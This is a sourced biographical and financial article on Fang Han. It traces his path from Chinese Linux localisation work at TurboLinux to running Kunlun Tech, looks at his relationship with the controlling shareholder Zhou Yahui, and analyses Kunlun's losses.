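# Fang Han: career from Chinese Linux developer to chairman of Kunlun Tech

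## Who Fang Han is, and the career before Kunlun Tech

Fang Han (方汉, born January 1974) is a Chinese software engineer and executive who runs Kunlun Tech Co., Ltd. (昆仑万维), an internet company listed in Shenzhen (stock code 300418). Kunlun builds AI models and earns almost all its revenue outside China. Fang has worked there since it was founded in March 2008 and has held its two top posts, general manager and chairman, simultaneously since September 2023. These dates come from *昆仑万维去年巨亏15.95亿 总经理方汉降薪但仍有94.32万* (齐, 2026), a career summary by the business reporter Qi Hongying. Before Kunlun, Fang worked as an engineer at a physics laboratory, a Linux company, a software supplier and an operator of social networks.

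### The two offices and the owner

Fang Han is both chairman (董事长) and general manager (总经理) of Kunlun Tech. In a Chinese listed company, the shareholders elect the directors, who elect one of themselves as chairman to preside over the board and appoint a general manager to run the business from day to day. The press usually translates general manager as CEO. Kunlun Tech (2026) recorded that seven directors were present and Fang presided as chairman when the board met on 10 August 2026 to consider a share listing in Hong Kong. He was still chairman on 23 November, when 齐 (2026) reported in *昆仑万维财务总监张为年薪111.75万元 超过董事长方汉* that the finance director earned more than he did.

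Fang runs Kunlun and chairs its board, but its founder, Zhou Yahui, is the controlling shareholder, according to the biography of Zhou that Opera, the browser company in Kunlun's group, gives its investors. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide who sits on the board. That person doesn't need to hold an office at the company, and may not need half the shares if the rest are spread among many owners.

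### How far the records can be trusted

Company filings are the best guide to dates and job titles, because companies are accountable to regulators and investors for what they file. Draft meeting rules that 昆仑万维 (2026) published in August, for use after the Hong Kong listing, require the company to give shareholders each board candidate's education and work history before a vote. The fullest English account of Fang's early career is a one-paragraph biography in the prospectus that Opera issued in July 2018, when it listed in the United States and Fang sat on its board. Such biographies rarely go beyond employer, title and years, though, and the facts in them usually come from the person described.

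Press summaries give more vivid detail but are less careful. Two articles on the same business site, published less than three weeks apart, disagree about Kunlun's results for the first quarter of 2026. Qi's article and Zhao Xinyu's *昆仑万维CEO方汉押注AI业绩怎样？* (赵, 2026) both put the loss at about 887 million yuan, but Qi says it narrowed from a year earlier and Zhao says it widened. At least one of them is wrong, and a quarterly loss is much easier to check than a claim about the 1990s. Market databases add little. Zonebourse, for example, gives both May 2021 and 2023 as the date Fang became general manager, and lists no jobs between 1995 and 2008.

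The best evidence of what an engineer did is technical writing from the time, such as release notes, manuals, mailing-list messages and the credits inside software packages. These documents are hard to embellish afterwards. But they mention people only by chance, so a missing name is weak evidence that someone wasn't involved.

### Physics, and internet work from 1994

Fang studied at the University of Science and Technology of China. Qi lists his department as modern physics, while Opera lists a bachelor's degree in nuclear technology, awarded in 1995. The most likely explanation is that he studied nuclear technology in the modern physics department.

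Qi dates Fang's internet work from 1994. China opened its first full connection to the global internet in April of that year, so Fang would have been one of the country's earliest internet developers, and still a student. But Qi names no employer or project for this work, and Opera starts his career a year later, with an engineering job at the Institute of High Energy Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He could plausibly have learned networking there, since the institute's physicists needed to exchange data with colleagues abroad and it put up China's first website in 1994. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and doesn't show what Fang himself did.

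Qi reports that in 1995 Fang looked after electronic instruments for the Beijing Electron Positron Collider, a machine that sends electrons and positrons, their antimatter counterparts, around a ring in opposite directions and makes them collide. Detectors register the resulting particles as faint electrical pulses, which electronics amplify, time and digitise so that a computer can store them. A graduate in nuclear technology would have been a natural hire. According to Opera, Fang was at the institute until 1998, but it is unclear whether he worked on the instruments for all three years.

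### What it took to make Linux work in Chinese

In 1998 Fang joined TurboLinux and, by Qi's account, worked as a senior engineer on Chinese Linux. Linux is a free operating system that dates from 1991. Companies and volunteer groups combine its core, the kernel, with thousands of other programs into a "distribution" that people can install. Most of the programmers who wrote those programs had languages with small alphabets in mind. Chinese localisation means making software display, accept and store Chinese characters, and in the late 1990s ordinary distributions had none of this built in.

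A computer stores text as numbers, and English needs so few that each letter fits in one byte, which has 256 possible values. Chinese needs thousands of characters, so the encodings of the day used two bytes for each. The mainland standard, GB 2312, is a grid of 94 rows and 94 columns, and 6,763 of its 8,836 places hold simplified Chinese characters. Taiwan and Hong Kong used Big5, which has about 13,000 traditional characters. The two encodings use the same bytes for different characters. In Big5, the bytes A4 A4 (in base-16 notation) stand for 中, "middle", but a program that reads them as GB 2312 will show い, a letter of the Japanese syllabary.

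Converting between them was possible but unreliable. For example, the simplified character 发 corresponds to both 發, "send out", and 髮, "hair", so a simple conversion table could not reliably produce the right one. The system used by Debian (1999), one of the larger distributions, forwarded messages from a simplified-Chinese mailing list to a second list, converted them from GB to Big5, and added a footer warning of errors because the conversion "is not done by a human".

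A simple font of the period drew each character as a grid of dots. At 16 by 16 dots, a Chinese character took 32 bytes, so the 6,763 characters of GB 2312 took about 216 kilobytes, compared with 4 kilobytes for a 256-symbol Western font at 8 by 16. That size was manageable, but the display hardware was an obstacle. In text mode, the standard PC display could hold at most 512 different symbols, so software had to draw every character as a picture to show Chinese on the Linux console, its plain text screen.

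Typing Chinese required a separate program, called an input method, that sits between the keyboard and the application. The user types a character's pronunciation in Latin letters or a code for its shape, then picks from the matching characters, and the input method sends only that choice to the application. Applications could also mishandle Chinese text. Each character took up two bytes and two columns of the screen, so a text editor that deleted one byte at a time would cut a character in half and could garble the rest of the line.

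Volunteers had working solutions to much of this before TurboLinux came to China. *The Chinese HOWTO* (Zhang, 1997), a manual from April 1997, covers a Chinese version of the X Window graphical system, two terminal programs that handle Chinese and several Chinese text editors, with instructions for obtaining, installing and patching them. *Linux Chinese HOWTO English Version* (Huang and Chen, 1998), from June 1998, is a fuller guide of the same kind and ends with the work still needed for a complete Chinese environment. So a determined user could write Chinese on Linux, but first had to find the separate programs and get them working together.

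### TurboLinux's Chinese edition

A commercial edition could spare users that work. Pacific HiTech, a Californian company that later renamed itself TurboLinux after its product, already sold a popular Japanese Linux. Japanese, like Chinese, needs two-byte encodings, large fonts and input methods, so much of the company's earlier work also applied to Chinese. In November 1998, diakka posted *Linux in China* on the technology forum Slashdot, relaying the company's plan to sell TurboLinux in China and asking what tools existed for using Chinese on Linux at all. Fang joined the company that year, so he arrived at or near the start of its Chinese business.

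The product grew quickly. The news site Linux Today reported that the Chinese edition fully supported both simplified and traditional characters and that the company was setting up training courses for engineers in China's ten largest cities. Version 4.0 moved to the 2.2.9 kernel, released in 1999, and Linux Today reported that its Beijing launch was expected to draw developers from Oracle, IBM and HP. Webster (2000) reported in *BW* that the company agreed in March 2000 to build a customised "Space Linux" for the China Aerospace Corporation.

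The most detailed account of the engineering is the release note *Unicon 3.0 release*, which Ma (2000) sent from the company's Beijing office in November 2000. Unicon, the part of TurboLinux that put Chinese on the console, displayed GB, Big5 and the larger mainland encoding GBK, as well as Japanese and Korean. It consisted of a small change to the kernel, a device driver and a separate input service, and existing console programs ran on it unmodified. Each virtual terminal kept its own font and input method, so a user could have Chinese on one and Japanese on another. Programmers could add new input methods as modules. The company published all the source code and included Unicon in every Chinese release of TurboLinux.

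Arthur Ma, who sent the note, signed as one of Unicon's authors and named no others, so it is unclear whether Fang was one. Opera dates Fang's time at TurboLinux from 1998 to 2000, without giving months, and Ma put the work on the new version at about half a year, so Fang could have left before it began.

### "Founder of Chinese Linux"

In the July 2026 profile, 赵 calls Fang 中文Linux奠基人, the person who laid the foundations of Chinese Linux, but cites no project, date or witness to support this. In August, 齐 described Fang more modestly on the same site, as a seasoned engineer from the early days of China's internet industry. Opera's biography gives only his job title, senior research and development engineer. Neither reporter quotes Fang on the subject.

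The strength of the claim depends on what Fang is supposed to have founded. It can hardly be the use of Chinese on Linux in general, because the tools in Zhang's manual were in circulation by April 1997, when Fang was on the staff of the physics institute. Fang could have contributed in spare time, as many Linux developers did, but neither reporter suggests it. Taiwanese volunteers also have a claim. Debian's *Start work on Free Software project*, one developer's recollections of the period, calls the Chinese Linux Extension (CLE) the first Chinese localisation project on Linux. That developer later helped merge CLE's packages into the Mandrake distribution.

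The claim is stronger for Chinese Linux as a commercial product. Linux Today excerpted a report that called the forthcoming TurboLinux Chinese "the first Chinese-language version" of Linux. If that is right, Fang was a senior engineer on the first commercial Chinese distribution, or joined soon after work on it began. But the credit would go to a team and to a company that brought its method from Japan.

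Others have a better claim than Fang to have developed Linux as a national project. China's government began to back Linux in 1998, according to IT World Canada, which also mentions China Computer Software Corporation's version, Cosix Linux. Wang (1999) told the newsletter LWN, in *RedFlag Linux OS with Chinese platform*, that the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software launched Red Flag Linux in August 1999 with Peking University's Founder Group and Compaq. The institute's deputy director, Li Mingshu, presided over the launch of another system, described in an *Australian Financial Review* excerpt on Linux Today as the world's first 64-bit Linux in Chinese. Claims to be first were evidently easy to make because each project could choose its own category.

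The dates and job titles support describing Fang as "an early developer of commercial Chinese Linux." Calling Fang a "founder" would require more evidence, such as a component that Fang wrote and other people came to depend on, or a project that would not have started without Fang. Such evidence could well survive, because Unicon's source code was public and free software usually names its authors in credit files and change logs. Until someone produces it, "founder" is best read as a journalist's compliment.

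### AsiaInfo and Oak Pacific, 2002 to 2007

Opera has Fang leaving TurboLinux in 2000 and starting his next job in 2002, and doesn't explain the time between. Qi's summary doesn't show this gap because it lists the later employers without years.

From 2002 to 2003 Fang was a senior research and development engineer at AsiaInfo, a software and IT services company. Fang then held the same title from 2003 to 2007 at Oak Pacific Interactive (千橡互动), which ran internet services and social networks. It was Fang's third employer in a row with that title. Neither Opera nor Qi describes the duties or names a product, so it is unclear whether Fang was still working on Linux or how far the job had moved towards consumer websites. The titles also do not show whether Fang managed people or budgets in these years.

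Zhou Yahui ran new business at Oak Pacific from November 2005 to March 2007, according to Opera's prospectus, which uses the group's later name, RenRen. He and Fang were therefore in the same group for about sixteen months. Zhou's new company, Kunlun, was established on 27 March 2008, according to CICC (中金公司), the investment bank that sponsored its stock-market listing. Fang joined Kunlun that month.

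## Company filings: Fang's offices at Kunlun and the relationship to Zhou Yahui

Fang Han took fifteen years to reach both of Kunlun's top posts. Listed companies in China must publish each director's term of office, shareholding and pay every year, so Kunlun's filings cover the later part of his rise well. Most of the dates below come from 昆仑万维's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), the company's annual report for 2025, which also gives Zhou's career and shareholding. 齐 gives the date Fang became general manager, and a news report on 昆仑万维 on the site ITBear covers the election of July 2026.

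| Date | Fang's offices at Kunlun | Zhou's offices at Kunlun |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Joins the company | Executive director and general manager |
| March 2011 | | Chairman and general manager |
| June 2018 | | Chairman only |
| April 2020 | | Director only |
| July 2020 | Director | |
| May 2021 | Director and general manager | Leaves the board |
| September 2023 | Chairman and general manager | |
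| January 2026 | | Director |
| July 2026 | Keeps both posts | Leaves the board |

### From engineer to chairman

The dates of Fang's posts at Kunlun are least certain for the first twelve years. 齐 lists two posts before 2021, deputy general manager and chief technology officer, but gives no years. Zonebourse lists Fang as vice president of a "Kunlun Tech Ltd." since 1 January 2013. This may be a garbled record of the deputy general manager post, since databases often use 1 January when only the year is known. The prospectus for Kunlun's 2015 share listing is the most likely place to find a reliable date, because Chinese prospectuses must describe senior managers' careers.

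Fang became a director on 17 July 2020, three months after Zhou gave up the chairmanship. On the same day, Zhang Wei became finance director and Lü Jie became deputy general manager and board secretary, posts they both still hold.

According to 齐 and Zonebourse, Fang became general manager on 31 May 2021. 昆仑万维's annual report lists his current term as starting on 3 November 2025, but that is almost certainly a renewal. The report's separate list of changes among directors and senior managers during 2025 shows two departures and one arrival, none of them Fang's.

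Fang did not directly succeed Zhou as either general manager or chairman. Zhou gave up the general manager's job in June 2018, nearly three years before Fang took it, and at least two people led the company between Zhou's chairmanship and Fang's. Each periodic report names the company head who vouches for its accounts. 昆仑万维's *2020 年第一季度报告* (2020), the report for the first quarter of 2020, names Wang Liwei. 昆仑万维's *2020 年年度报告* (2021), published in April 2021, names Jin Tian, as does 昆仑万维's *2023 年半年度报告* (2023), published in August 2023. Fang replaced Jin as chairman less than three weeks later, on 11 September. Fang is now also the company's legal representative, the person whose signature binds it.

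### A seat on Opera's board

Fang also sat on Opera's board from 2018 to 10 December 2019, according to Zonebourse, and Opera's own documents match these dates. He was a director when Opera issued its prospectus in July 2018, and Opera (2019) announced on 10 December 2019 that he had resigned "to focus on his other pursuits." Opera (2019) filed the same text with the US securities regulator, signed by Zhou, then its chairman and chief executive. It is unclear what the other pursuits were, though Fang joined Kunlun's board seven months later.

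Jin Tian, whom Fang would later replace at Kunlun, took over Fang's seat on Opera's board. Opera said Jin was replacing "another Kunlun executive", which suggests that the seat belonged to Kunlun as an investor and that Kunlun chose which of its managers would fill it. Jin had worked in commercial banking, and Opera wanted help with financial technology. Fang's directorship is therefore better evidence of his standing inside Kunlun than of any personal part in running Opera.

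### Zhou's offices and the return in 2026

Zhou, an entrepreneur, is three years younger than Fang. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in 1999, ran an internet company called Huoshen from 2000 to 2004, then returned to Tsinghua for a master's degree. After his time at Oak Pacific, he ran another Beijing company, JiNaiTe, for a year before founding Kunlun.

The two published accounts of Zhou's career at Kunlun differ slightly. *James Yahui Zhou*, Opera's investor biography, lists him as general manager only until March 2011 and as chairman after that. Kunlun's regulated filing (昆仑万维) lists him in both posts from March 2011 to June 2018, and is probably right because the company was describing its own offices. If so, Kunlun had one person in both posts for seven years before Fang, though Zhou was also the controlling shareholder and could vote for himself.

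Zhou was chairman and chief executive of Opera from July 2016 to October 2025, when he became executive chairman. Duke Kunshan University also describes him as the founder of Kunlun Capital and the chairman of OPay, a financial technology company he founded in 2018.

Zhou left Kunlun's board in May 2021, the month Fang became general manager, and returned in January 2026. A director named Huang Guoqiang had resigned for personal reasons in December 2025, and the board nominated Zhou for the seat, according to FilingReader Intelligence's *Kunlun Tech announces board changes, secures 70m yuan credit facility* (2025), a machine-written summary of the company's announcement. The board's nomination committee, which consisted of Fang and two other directors, first had to approve Zhou, whose votes could remove Fang.

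The reason Zhou took the seat himself is less clear. FilingReader Intelligence mentions a rule that managers and employee representatives may not fill more than half of the board, but this can't be the reason. Only two of the seven directors, Fang and Lü, were managers, so even a third manager would have been within the limit. Judging by the dates, I think he most likely took it as a stopgap.

The board's three-year term was due to end on 13 July 2026, so anyone who took the seat would hold it for only about six months. But Zhou may also have wanted a vote on a particular matter.

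Zhou left the board when shareholders elected a new one on 10 July 2026. The ITBear report on 昆仑万维 says the company did not disclose his next role. It describes Liu Xiaoyu and Pang Jilei as new directors, but Liu had been on the board since September 2023. Of the two, only Pang was new, and in effect replaced Zhou.

### Where the two men met

Fang and Zhou could well have met at Oak Pacific, but the filings don't establish it. 昆仑万维 lists Zhou's employer there as 千橡世纪科技发展（北京）有限公司, a slightly different name from that of Fang's employer, so the two men probably worked for separate companies in the group. Zhou's new business would have needed engineers, so the two had a reason to work together. But Zhou was still completing his master's degree for about half of the sixteen months they were both there.

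Fang and Zhou had very likely met by March 2008, because Fang joined Kunlun in its first month and people who join a company that early usually know the founder. They could also have met earlier, when Fang worked at AsiaInfo and Zhou was already running an internet company, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### How Zhou controls Kunlun with a quarter of the votes

At the end of 2025 Zhou personally owned 145 million Kunlun shares, or 11.56% of the company. Beijing Yingrui Century, a partnership, owned another 190 million, or 15.11%. Zhou is Yingrui's managing partner, and Kunlun lists the two as parties acting in concert, meaning they vote together. Kunlun has no class of shares with extra votes, so Zhou controls about 26.7% of the votes. The next largest holder, Li Qiong, has 7.67%. None of the other shareholders, who number about 150,000, has as much as 2%.

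A stake of 26.7% is enough because most small shareholders don't vote. To defeat Zhou on an ordinary motion, the owners of more than 36% of the other shares would have to vote against him.

A meeting on 24 December 2025 shows how far Kunlun is from that. Shareholders voted on whether the company should guarantee bank credit for a subsidiary. FilingReader Intelligence's *Kunlun Tech shareholders approve subsidiary guarantees for 2026* (2025) reports that owners of only 13.1% of the shares took part and that the motion passed with 91.8% of the votes. But small and medium investors, whose votes the company counts separately, cast 67% of theirs against it.

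The summary doesn't name the large shareholders who voted. About 165 million shares were voted, fewer than Yingrui alone owns, so Yingrui can't have voted its full holding. If Zhou voted his personal 145 million shares in favour and small investors held the remaining 20 million, the yes vote comes to 91.8%, exactly the published result. Zhou therefore seems to have carried the motion alone, against two-thirds of the small investors' votes and without using his larger holding, Yingrui's shares.

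This control looks likely to last. In July 2024 Zhou and Yingrui promised not to sell any Kunlun shares for five years. Zhou also promised to buy more shares with his after-tax dividends for 2023 to 2027, though he will have none to spend for 2025 because the board proposed no dividend for that year.

### Fang's shares and pay

Fang has no comparable power as an owner. 昆仑万维's table of directors' holdings lists him with zero shares at both the start and the end of 2025, but such tables normally cover only shares in a director's own name. Zhou's promise about dividends refers to his own part of Yingrui's income, which implies that the partnership has other members. The shareholder tables don't name them, so Fang could be one of them and hold an indirect interest.

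Fang has been chief executive for five years but holds no shares, which is surprising because Kunlun grants them widely. Its award plans let employees buy new shares at a fixed, low price if they stay and the company meets its targets. In April 2025 it granted 67.6 million shares on these terms to 714 people, at 18.79 yuan each, but no director or senior manager received an award that year. Kunlun also delivered 23.9 million shares under older plans during 2025, but Fang's holding stayed at zero.

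昆仑万维 (2025) described the 432 people in one of those older plans as core technical staff. The label was evidently loose, since the recipients included Jin Tian, the former chairman, whose degree is in marketing. 昆仑万维 also awarded 42 million shares to 80 people in March 2023. It is unclear whether Fang was one of them, but if he was, he probably received few shares. Directors of Chinese listed companies can generally sell no more than a quarter of their shares in a year, so a large block delivered before 2025 would still have shown in his holdings.

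Fang's pay fell 71% in two years, from 3.271 million yuan in 2023 to 1.337 million in 2024 and 0.943 million in 2025, according to 齐. In November, 齐 reported that Zhang Wei, the finance director, earned 1.285 million yuan in 2024 and 1.118 million in 2025. Fang earned slightly more than Zhang in 2024 but about 174,000 yuan less in 2025, when Zhang was the best-paid member of the board and senior management.

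The cuts came while Kunlun was making large losses, and the two may be connected. The annual report gives only one pre-tax total for each person and doesn't separate salary from bonus. Fang may have lost a bonus, taken a voluntary cut or both. The board sets executives' pay and shareholders approve directors' pay, so Fang could not have fixed the amount alone.

### Who decides in practice

Fang has a great deal of formal authority because he is both chairman and general manager, which weakens the usual check of a chairman on a general manager. Three of the seven directors are independent, meaning they have no other ties to the company, but Zhou is the strongest check on Fang. Fang has one vote on the board and apparently none as a shareholder, and he could hardly have kept his seat in July 2026 against Zhou's wishes.

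Opera is a subsidiary of Kunlun, so Zhou, as Opera's executive chairman, leads a business that belongs to the company Fang heads. Zhou, however, owns more of Kunlun than Fang does.

Zhou also had ties to Kunlun's management and directors while he had no board seat. In June 2025 the board, chaired by Fang, approved a bank credit line of up to 200 million yuan that Zhou personally guaranteed without charging a fee. One director, Liu Xiaoyu, is the paid chairman of a new-energy company where Zhou is also a director. These ties would make it easy for Zhou's views to reach the board, though they don't show that he gives instructions.

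Kunlun Tech states that its controlling shareholder has not bypassed the shareholders' meeting to interfere in its decisions. This is weak evidence, because regulators expect such independence and companies routinely affirm it. Zhou made a more specific promise in 2020 that Kunlun's senior managers would serve other companies he controls only as directors or supervisors, and would take no pay from them. As far as the annual report shows, Fang complies, because his only listed outside post is an unpaid directorship at a human resources technology company.

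Zhou has other businesses, so it is plausible that he leaves daily management to Fang and keeps a say in the largest decisions. Testing this would take evidence such as accounts from people who worked with both men, or correspondence about a decision on which they disagreed. Board records are unlikely to help, because no director raised an objection in 2025. The board met seventeen times that year, all but once mainly remotely. Zhou was back on the board by 1 July 2026, when Kunlun's directors met with Fang presiding. They approved a bank credit line and the surrender of a telecoms licence, each by seven votes to none.

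## Financial reports: Opera, the other holdings and the results under Fang

Kunlun started in 2008 as an online games company. Zhou Yahui then turned it into an owner of foreign internet businesses, mostly by buying them, and this change was largely complete before Fang became general manager in May 2021. Revenue grew by 69% between 2021 and 2025, while the company went from a yearly profit of about 1.5 billion yuan to a loss of about 1.6 billion.

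### From games to foreign internet companies

Kunlun moved into overseas markets in 2009, according to 昆仑万维, and began buying stakes in other companies after its 2015 listing. In January 2016 it paid $93 million for 60% of Grindr, an American dating app used mainly by gay men, and two years later it bought the rest for $152 million. Grindr held its users' locations and, for some, their HIV status. In 2019 the US committee that reviews foreign investments told Kunlun that Chinese ownership of the app was a national security risk. Kunlun agreed in March 2020 to sell its 98.59% stake to an American buyer for $608.5 million.

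Kunlun was forced to sell Grindr but made a profit, since the price was more than twice what it had paid. Fang was not yet on Kunlun's board and became general manager fourteen months later, so Grindr isn't part of his record in that job.

For 2020, Kunlun Tech described three main businesses: Opera, Star Group and GameArk. Star Group runs StarMaker, a karaoke and social app with users mainly in Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Europe and South America. GameArk, the games business, earned more than half its revenue abroad.

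Games have become less important to Kunlun since then. In August 2026 it announced the sale of 99% of Xianlai, a maker of card and mahjong games for the Chinese market, for 750 million yuan (雷, 2026, *昆仑万维重注短剧，周亚辉重排AI资产*). The same month the board proposed removing internet games from the parent company's registered lines of business (昆仑万维). Subsidiaries can still make games, and one is developing a school-life game with AI characters.

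### Opera

Opera began as a Norwegian browser company. In 2016 a group of Chinese investors that included Kunlun and the security-software company Qihoo 360 offered about $1.2 billion for the whole company. The deal did not get regulators' approval in time, so the group bought only the browser business, for about $600 million. That business became today's Opera, which listed on Nasdaq in July 2018 at $12 a share and raised about $115 million. Fang was a director of Opera at the time.

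At the time of the listing, Kunlun owned a little under half of Opera, and Zhou owned a separate stake through another company. Because Kunlun lacked a majority, it recorded only its share of Opera's profit. Around the end of 2020 it bought some of Zhou's shares, which raised its stake above half. It then began to consolidate Opera, adding all of Opera's revenue and costs to its own. Kunlun's attributable net profit still excludes the part of Opera's profit that belongs to other shareholders. Consolidation accounts for much of the increase in Kunlun's revenue from about 2.7 billion yuan in 2020 to 4.85 billion in 2021.

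Kunlun now owns roughly 69% of Opera. Its stake rose further when Opera bought back Qihoo's shares in 2022. Opera's dividends provide a rough check on the present figure. Opera pays 40 US cents a share twice a year on about 90 million US-traded shares, or $36 million each time. In the first quarter of 2026, Kunlun's subsidiaries paid 78 million yuan, about $11 million, to their minority owners. If all of that was Opera's dividend, minority owners hold about 31% of Opera.

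Opera's browsers are free. The company earns money from advertising and from search engines, which pay for the searches its users make. In the first half of 2026, it had about 288 million monthly users and earned $232 million from advertising and $120 million from search. Its revenue was $480 million in 2024 (昆仑万维's *2024年年度报告* (2025)) and $615 million in 2025 (昆仑万维). At the exchange rates of the time, Opera accounted for about 60% of Kunlun's revenue in 2024 and 54% in 2025. Its share fell to about 46% in the first half of 2026, even though its revenue grew by 24%, because Kunlun's short-drama business grew much faster.

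雷 puts Opera's net profit for the first half of 2026 at $52 million, or about 360 million yuan, of which about 250 million belongs to Kunlun. Excluding one-off items, the group as a whole lost 457 million yuan in that half, according to 第一财经's *昆仑万维：上半年净利润10.88亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026), so everything apart from Opera lost about 700 million. This is only an estimate, because the two companies follow different accounting rules. Opera's share of group profit can't be expressed as a percentage for years when the group lost money.

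Kunlun can't simply spend Opera's profit on AI, because Opera is a separate listed company. Kunlun normally gets cash from it only as dividends, about $50 million a year at the current rate.

### Short dramas, chips and the rest

雷 gives revenue for four of Kunlun's business lines in the first half of 2026. The last row of the table is the rest of the 5.359 billion yuan total. Judging by their 2024 revenue, social apps probably make up most of it, which would put them ahead of AI software.

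| Business, first half of 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2.033 | 38% |
| Short dramas | 1.535 | 29% |
| Opera's search revenue | 0.830 | 15% |
| AI software | 0.220 | 4% |
| Everything else, including social apps and games | 0.741 | 14% |

Opera earned about 1.6 billion yuan of the advertising revenue. Much of the rest probably came from FreeReels, one of Kunlun's two apps for short dramas, which are series made for phones with episodes of a minute or two. FreeReels is free and carries advertisements, while viewers pay on the other app, DramaWave. The two apps took in nearly $36 million in December 2025, over $65 million in June 2026 and nearly $100 million in September.

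Kunlun counts its short-drama apps as part of its AI business, and they bring in most of the revenue it reports under "Skywork AI". It reported 4.321 billion yuan of Skywork AI revenue for the first three quarters of 2026, 48% of the company's total. Kunlun grouped short dramas with social networks in its report for 2024 and moved them to Skywork in the 2025 report.

The label fits better than it used to. AI generated more than 90% of DramaWave's new series in July 2026, according to the company's own account in 第一财经's *昆仑万维2026上半年营收同比增长43.55%至53.59亿，全栈AI战略进入商业兑现期* (2026), and more than 95% in September. But the customers are paying for entertainment. Revenue from AI software, the closest item in the accounts to selling AI itself, is about 4% of the total.

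The social apps are StarMaker and Linky, where users talk to AI characters. Linky made its first reported monthly profit in September 2026. Mureka, which generates songs, was taking in about $1 million a month in March 2025.

Kunlun no longer consolidates the accounts of Aijie Kexin (艾捷科芯), its chip company, which designs AI processors. In April 2026 Aijie Kexin raised 550 million yuan, 450 million from outside investors and the rest from its own managers. Kunlun did not invest in the round, so its stake fell from 58% to 48.6% and it lost control of the company.

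Kunlun also owns minority stakes in many companies, including the self-driving car company Pony.ai, the database company PingCAP and an Indonesian coffee chain. These stakes and its other financial investments made up about half of its total assets at the end of 2025. Changes in their value are included in Kunlun's profit every quarter, which makes its results hard to interpret.

### Revenue and profit since 2021

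| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Attributable net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.850 | 1.547 |
| 2022 | 4.736 | 1.153 |
| 2023 | 4.915 | 1.258 |
| 2024 | 5.662 | −1.595 |
| 2025 | 8.198 | −1.593 |
| January to September 2026 | 8.937 | 0.003 |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 match the annual report (昆仑万维). The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from 赵, whose numbers for the later years are correct.

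One-off items, mostly gains on financial investments, supplied 599 million yuan of Kunlun's 2023 profit. Excluding such items, Kunlun earned 660 million yuan in 2023 and lost 1.643 billion in 2024, a swing of 2.3 billion. Research spending rose by about 570 million yuan in 2024, which accounts for about a quarter of the change. The company also blamed swings in the capital markets.

### Where the money went in 2025

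Kunlun spent 4.182 billion yuan on selling in 2025, or 51% of its revenue, and 1.676 billion on research, or 20%. Because 94.2% of its revenue, 7.723 billion yuan, came from outside China, much of the selling cost went on winning users abroad. Some went to the companies that process their payments.

Selling costs grew by 1.88 billion yuan in a year, while research spending grew by only 0.13 billion. The brokerage analysts 张 and 陈 (2026), in *昆仑万维（300418.SZ）年报及1季报点评*, therefore list selling costs first among the causes of the loss. Kunlun Tech itself lists research first and marketing second.

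The company also mentions temporary investment losses, and investments did hurt particular quarters, especially the first. Over the full year, however, its one-off gain of 276 million yuan on financial assets exceeded the roughly 77 million lost by its investment subsidiaries, leaving it about 200 million ahead on these items before tax and minority owners' shares.

AI's share of the 2025 loss depends on which spending counts as AI. The narrower measure is research spending, which slightly exceeded the whole loss of 1.6 billion yuan. But Kunlun had already spent about 0.97 billion on research in 2023 and made a profit that year. If research spending had stayed at that level, the 2025 loss would have been roughly 0.9 billion. The growth in research spending since 2023 therefore accounts for less than half of the loss, and some of that research was probably for Opera and other products.

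A broader measure that includes marketing for everything Kunlun calls an AI product would account for the entire loss. But most of the growth in marketing spending seems to have gone to short dramas, whose revenue rose by about 1.45 billion yuan in 2025, to 1.617 billion. It is therefore more accurate to attribute the loss to building an audience for video than to building AI models.

At an online results meeting, managers defended the marketing spending as a strategic move to win the overseas short-drama market, according to 昆仑万维. They said that users' payments over time would cover the cost of attracting them, and that selling costs would return to a reasonable share of revenue.

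This could be right. A company pays for an advertisement once, while a viewer who stays may pay for years, so a fast-growing app can lose money even if each user is eventually profitable. Testing this would require knowing how many of the viewers who joined in a given month are still paying six or twelve months later, and how much. Kunlun instead publishes monthly users, takings and viewing time, and heavy advertising can raise users and takings even if most viewers soon leave.

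So far, selling costs have risen as a share of revenue, reaching 62% in the first quarter of 2026 and 69% in the third. At Opera, by contrast, revenue grew by 25% in the second quarter while marketing and distribution costs grew by 6%. But people use a browser every day out of habit, while viewers who finish a drama need a reason to start another. Even the brokers 陈, 陈 and 赵 (2026), who recommend Kunlun's shares, expect little growth in earnings before 2028. In *昆仑万维(300418)：26Q3收入维持高速增长*, they forecast earnings of 0.20 yuan a share for 2026, 0.22 for 2027 and 1.12 for 2028.

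### Did the first-quarter loss grow or shrink?

昆仑万维's *2026年第一季度报告* (2026) gives an attributable loss of 887.0 million yuan, up 15.34% from 769.0 million a year earlier, so Zhao was right and Qi was wrong about whether the loss grew.

The mistake is understandable because the report prints the change as "−15.34%", meaning that profit fell, and a reader who knows the figure is a loss can take the minus sign to mean that the loss shrank. A few pages later, the report does use the minus sign that way, printing "−40.16%" beside the change in the value of Kunlun's investments, where the loss shrank from 491 million yuan to 294 million.

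The ordinary business did worse than the headline figure suggests. Excluding investments and a few small items, Kunlun's costs exceeded its revenue by 599 million yuan, up 47% from 408 million a year before. Selling costs rose by 83%. Research spending fell by 11%, so it can't explain the larger shortfall.

### The small profit of 2026

Kunlun reported an attributable profit of 2.6 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of 665 million in the same period of 2025 (昆仑万维). The improvement came from the chip company, Aijie Kexin. When a parent loses control of a subsidiary, accounting rules require it to value the stake it keeps at the market price and record the difference from book value as a gain or loss. The April fundraising valued Aijie Kexin at 4.05 billion yuan, which made Kunlun's remaining stake worth about 1.97 billion. Kunlun reported investment income of 1.479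 billion yuan for the first half, mainly from this revaluation (昆仑万维).

The gain brought Kunlun no cash, because the new investors paid the chip company. Excluding one-off items, Kunlun lost 1.546 billion yuan in the nine months, more than twice the 674 million it had lost on the same basis a year earlier.

齐 puts the third-quarter loss alone at 1.085 billion yuan. According to 雷's figures, Kunlun made a gross profit of 2.66 billion yuan but spent 2.48 billion on selling. Administration, research and interest cost another 0.73 billion, so the ordinary business lost about 0.54 billion. Investments lost a further 0.63 billion. AI research cost at most 0.36 billion and contributed less to the loss than selling expenses or investments did.

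Cash flow improved, partly because Kunlun put off paying its bills. Its operations used 201 million yuan in the nine months, compared with 734 million a year earlier, while the amount it owed suppliers rose by about 1.4 billion yuan, mainly for marketing.

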